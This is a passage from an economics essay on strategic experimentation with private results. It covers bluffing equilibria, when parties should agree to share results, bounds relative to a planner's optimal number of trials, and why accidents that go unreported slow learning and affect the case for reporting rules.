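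Murto and Välimäki show that the timing and size of the waves remain unpredictable however many firms there are. Watching others helps firms with good prospects by making them less likely to give up too soon, but it hurts firms with bad prospects by keeping them in the market too long. An earlier paper, Murto and Välimäki's *Learning in a Model of Exit*, finds that in a large group nearly everyone makes the right choice eventually, but payoffs are still well below what the firms could get by sharing their information.

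### Agreeing when to talk

If sharing is so valuable, the parties might tell each other their results. Heidhues, Rady and Strack allow this in the 2015 published version of their paper on private payoffs, and they also let parties return to the risky arm after leaving it. A party that has had a success has no reason to lie about it, because it already knows that the arm is good. The main question is when the parties should talk.

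If the parties share results as soon as they get them, the free-riding of the public game returns. In the breakthrough example, suppose instead that the two parties agree to keep their results private for 6.1 years and then reveal them. Together they will have run the 12.3 trial-years that the planner wants. Just before the reveal, a party without a success puts the probability that the arm is bad at 0.59, because it knows only about its own failures. If it knew about both sets of failures, it would put the probability at 0.83. At 0.59, using the risky arm loses 0.19 a year and gains 0.24, even though the party is about to learn the other's results, so it is willing to continue until the agreed date.

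The secrecy does no harm in this case, because both parties would use the risky arm until then whatever they heard, and afterwards they have all the information. But if they start at a belief of 0.6 instead of 0.3, neither finds the last trials worth running, and the plan fails. This fits the general result of Heidhues and colleagues that parties can reach the planner's level of experimentation if they are optimistic enough at the start.

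Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026), in *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, object that parties in these equilibria keep believing an announced success even if the announcer returns to the safe arm, which nobody who had really had a success would do.

### Hiding a lack of success

Renault and colleagues do not let the two parties talk, so they can communicate only through their actions. The parties take turns choosing between the arms, and each can switch as often as it likes. Renault and colleagues assume that when a party returns to the safe arm, it reveals that its earlier trials failed.

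For example, suppose a trial in their model costs 1. Each trial pays 4 with probability one half if the technology is good, and otherwise pays nothing. A payoff in the next period is worth 60% of the same payoff now. The probability that the technology is bad starts at one third. It rises to 0.50 after one failed trial, then to 0.67, 0.80 and 0.89 after the next three failures.

| | Trials if none succeeds | Belief after the last trial | Joint expected payoff |
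|---|---|---|---|
| Results public | 2 | 0.67 | 2.17 |
| Planner | 3 | 0.80 | 2.27 |
| Results private | 4 | 0.89 | 2.15 |

With public results, the parties stop after one failure each, because their shared belief of 0.67 is past the lone party's cutoff of 0.64. With private results, each has seen only its own failure, so its belief is 0.50 and it tries again. Keeping results private therefore raises the total from two trials to four, but three would be best for the pair, and four leaves them slightly worse off than two.

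Private results also allow a party to bluff. Suppose party B has just returned to the safe arm, which shows that its trials have failed. Party A has had no success either, and puts the probability that the technology is bad at 0.65. A would lose 0.30 on average from another trial and gain information worth 0.26, so on its own it would stop. But if B expects A to carry on only after a success, another trial by A will convince B that the technology is good, and B will try again too. If B succeeds, it will keep using the technology, and A will learn that the technology is good. The two trials together are worth 0.34 to A, more than the 0.30 it expects to lose on its own trial, so A does better by bluffing.

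B can work this out too. If A would bluff at this point, another trial by A no longer shows that A has had a success. Renault and colleagues therefore look for the belief at which a bluff stops being worthwhile even if it works, which they call the encouragement cutoff. In the example it is 0.664. After two failures of its own, each party has a belief of 0.667, just past the cutoff, so neither bluffs and both stop. Encouraging others by bluffing differs from the encouragement effect in Bolton and Harris, where a party hopes to encourage others with a real success that everyone can see.

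### Between one and two times the optimum

In a December 2025 version, which shared its title with the paper by Heidhues and colleagues, the parties run at least as many trials as the planner would, and at most twice as many, when no trial succeeds. The version accepted by *Theoretical Economics* in May 2026 has a slightly weaker lower bound. If the planner would run *N* trials, the parties run between *N* − 2 and 2*N*. The possible shortfall of two trials matters mainly when *N* is small, such as three. The upper bound cannot be lowered, because for some parameters the total comes arbitrarily close to 2*N*. With more than two parties, the upper bound is *N* times the number of parties.

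Both bounds apply only to equilibria in which nobody randomizes, and only if the parties start out optimistic enough that a lone party would run a trial. When the parties are very patient, such equilibria may not exist unless a good technology succeeds in nearly every trial. When parties do randomize, trials can stop at a belief where a bluff would still have been worthwhile. The bounds also depend on the assumption about what a return to the safe arm reveals. Without it, the December version finds equilibria with about 2.3 times the planner's number of trials.

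In every equilibrium, with or without randomization, the parties eventually stop if no trial succeeds, but only after running at least as many trials as they would if results were public.

### Estimates made before the first trial

Parties may also disagree before anyone has tried the technology, because each has its own risk assessment. Suppose the technology is dangerous with probability 0.3, and ten parties each commission a private study that gives the right answer 80% of the time. A reassuring study lowers a party's estimate of that probability to 0.10, and an alarming one raises it to 0.63.

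If the technology is dangerous, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten studies is wrongly reassuring. In the opening two-period example, a party with a reassuring study would use the technology at once if it considered only its own information. If the harm falls on everyone, one party acting on a mistaken study is enough to expose them all.

A reassured party could instead wait a moment to see whether anyone else starts. If any other reassured party would have started at once and nobody does, the other nine studies must have been alarming, and the technology is almost certainly dangerous. But if every reassured party waits, they learn nothing from seeing that nobody has started.

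Murto and Välimäki (2011), in *Delay and Information Aggregation in Stopping Games with Private Information*, analyse parties with private information who choose when to invest and learn from earlier investments. Even in the best symmetric equilibrium, they invest later than they would if they pooled what they knew. Large groups have enough information between them to make the right choice, but the outcome still depends partly on chance.

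### Which results apply to accidents

Murto and Välimäki's exit game covers bad news exactly, because they show that it is equivalent to a game in which firms test their own projects before making an irreversible investment. Only a bad project can fail a test, and only the firm running the test sees the failure. Each firm becomes more confident as its tests go well, as in the survival update, and invests when it is confident enough.

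The waves of exits therefore become waves of adoption. When one firm adopts the technology, the others learn that its tests have gone well, and some of them follow. If dangerous projects are common, firms in a large group that have seen no failures adopt at about the time they would choose if they knew that such projects were common. If dangerous projects are rare, the firms learn this too late and adopt later than they should. But the only drawback of testing in this model is delay, so the equivalence between exit and adoption does not apply to parties that must risk an accident to learn.

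Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille allow both gains and losses in their model, in which quitting is final, but they assume that no single result is conclusive and that a result can be arbitrarily strong evidence in either direction. In *Breakdowns*, an accident is conclusive and a clean trial is weak evidence, so their theorems don't apply directly to it. Renault and colleagues' bounds cover only good news, and nobody seems to have proved similar bounds for accidents.

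In *Breakdowns*, a party that has had an accident knows that the machines are bad. It has nothing to learn from its neighbour's trials, so it would probably gain nothing by pretending that all is well and would switch to the safe machine. If the neighbour can see the switch, it learns of the accident almost as quickly as it would from a public report.

Privacy might even reduce free-riding here. In the two-party example, the safe machine costs 2 per period. If both parties are using the risky machine at a belief of 0.40 and continue until there is an accident, each expects a cost of 1.60. When results are public, a party can lower its expected cost to 1.55 by pausing for about 0.29 periods while its neighbour carries on. When results are private, the neighbour takes the pause as a sign of an accident and stops too, so the party has no trials to learn from and the same pause raises its expected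 cost to 1.70.

This is only a sketch, and it doesn't explain how the trials begin. A party that has never used the risky machine can't have had an accident with it, so its neighbour would not be alarmed if that party held back at the start. The sketch also assumes that a party that has had an accident has good reason to stop.

### Accidents that nobody reports

A real company may keep using a technology after an accident because it bears only part of the loss, or because it fears that stopping would alarm customers, investors or a regulator. Its continued use is then not evidence that the technology is safe, and outsiders have to rely on the accidents that become public.

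Suppose that users continue after unreported accidents, and that each accident becomes public with probability *q*. If the hazard rate is λ, a trial of a dangerous technology produces no reported accident with probability 1 − *q*λ. With an initial belief of 0.3 and λ = 0.2, a public record with no accidents has the following effect.

| Share of accidents reported | Belief after ten trials | Trials needed to bring the belief down to 0.044 |
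|---|---|---|
| All | 0.044 | 10 |
| Half | 0.130 | 22 |
| A quarter | 0.204 | 44 |
| A tenth | 0.259 | 111 |
| None | 0.300 | Never |

Suppose only a quarter of accidents become public. After ten trials with no reported accident, an observer who wrongly assumed full reporting would put the probability that the technology is dangerous at 0.044, when it should be 0.204. The same observer would put the probability of an accident in the next trial at 0.9% instead of 4.1%.

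Delay may do more harm than the mistaken beliefs. When every accident is reported, the first accident reveals that a technology is dangerous, after five trials on average. When only a quarter are reported, it takes an average of twenty trials and four accidents. With poor reporting, the planner in *Breakdowns* would have to be more cautious, because one accident might no longer warn everyone.

### Who gains from secrecy

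In a purely informational game, a party that has had a conclusive accident gains nothing by either hiding or reporting it, so even a small legal or commercial penalty for having an accident could lead the party to hide it.

A party with a clean record has more reason to be open about it, because this may encourage its neighbours to run trials that are useful to it. But a party with competitors may prefer them to stay worried and out of the market. When trials can produce good news, the party with the most reason to hide its results is one that has had no success and wants its partner to keep trying.

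In the models of breakthroughs, requiring parties to publish every result leads to fewer trials. In the example where each trial costs 1, the total falls from four to two, although the parties are slightly better off. When quitting is final, required publication also cuts wasteful trials and raises each party's payoff. A reporting rule would therefore look like a failure in both cases if it were judged only by the number of trials.

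Better accident reporting makes it easier to learn by watching others. Suppose a party joins once its belief that the technology is dangerous falls below 0.1. Starting from 0.3, it must watch seven trials with no reported accident if all accidents are reported, but 27 if only a quarter are. Full reporting makes waiting more attractive in the short run, because the answer comes sooner. It also shortens the time a cautious party stays out and reduces the number of people a dangerous technology injures before everyone gives it up.

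The case for reporting is weakest when outsiders can already clearly see the technology being used and a user would stop after an accident anyway. A report would add little, and in the two-party example would make it worthwhile to pause again. The case is strongest when users carry on after accidents and others bear much of the harm. Secrecy then does little to discourage free-riding, because waiting does not protect bystanders.

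A regulator could require companies to report accidents immediately while letting them keep commercial successes and failures private for a time. Halac and colleagues, cited by Renault and colleagues, found that under certain conditions the organizer of an innovation contest does best to hide news of successes so that the other contestants keep trying. This is a reason to hide news about whether an invention is feasible, but not news that it has hurt somebody.
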